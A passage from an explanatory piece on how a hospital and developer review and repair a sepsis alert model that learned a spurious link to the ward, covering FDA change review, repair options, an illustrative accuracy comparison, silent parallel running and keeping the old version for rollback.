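The user's correction should go to the hospital's reviewers without changing the live model. If the alert is a regulated device, the developer may need a new FDA review for a significant change, unless an authorised plan covers the change. A model that changed with every correction would also never stay the same long enough for anyone to measure its accuracy.

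The reviewers first confirm that the model uses the ward, and ask doctors from both wards whether it should. The developer then chooses a repair. The best option is to use records from after the testing policy changed, because they show how the ward and sepsis are related now, and nobody has to guess which features are irrelevant. If there are too few of these records, Dembinsky and colleagues' results suggest trying altered copies before a penalty on explanations.

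Next, the developer compares the old and new versions on patients whom neither has seen. The results might look like this:

| | Current version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the old testing policy | 84% | 82% |
| Accuracy under the new testing policy | 62% | 77% |
| Alerts that change when the tester swaps the ward and the ordering doctor | 30% | 4% |

A tester who had only the old records would reject the correction, because it appears to make the model slightly worse. The second row shows why the hospital needs the correction, and the third shows that the link has not moved to the doctors' names. The tester should also check each group of patients separately.

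If the new version passes, the hospital can run it silently alongside the old one for a few weeks, then switch over on an announced date and tell users what has changed. It should keep the old version ready in case the new one misses patients the old one would have caught.
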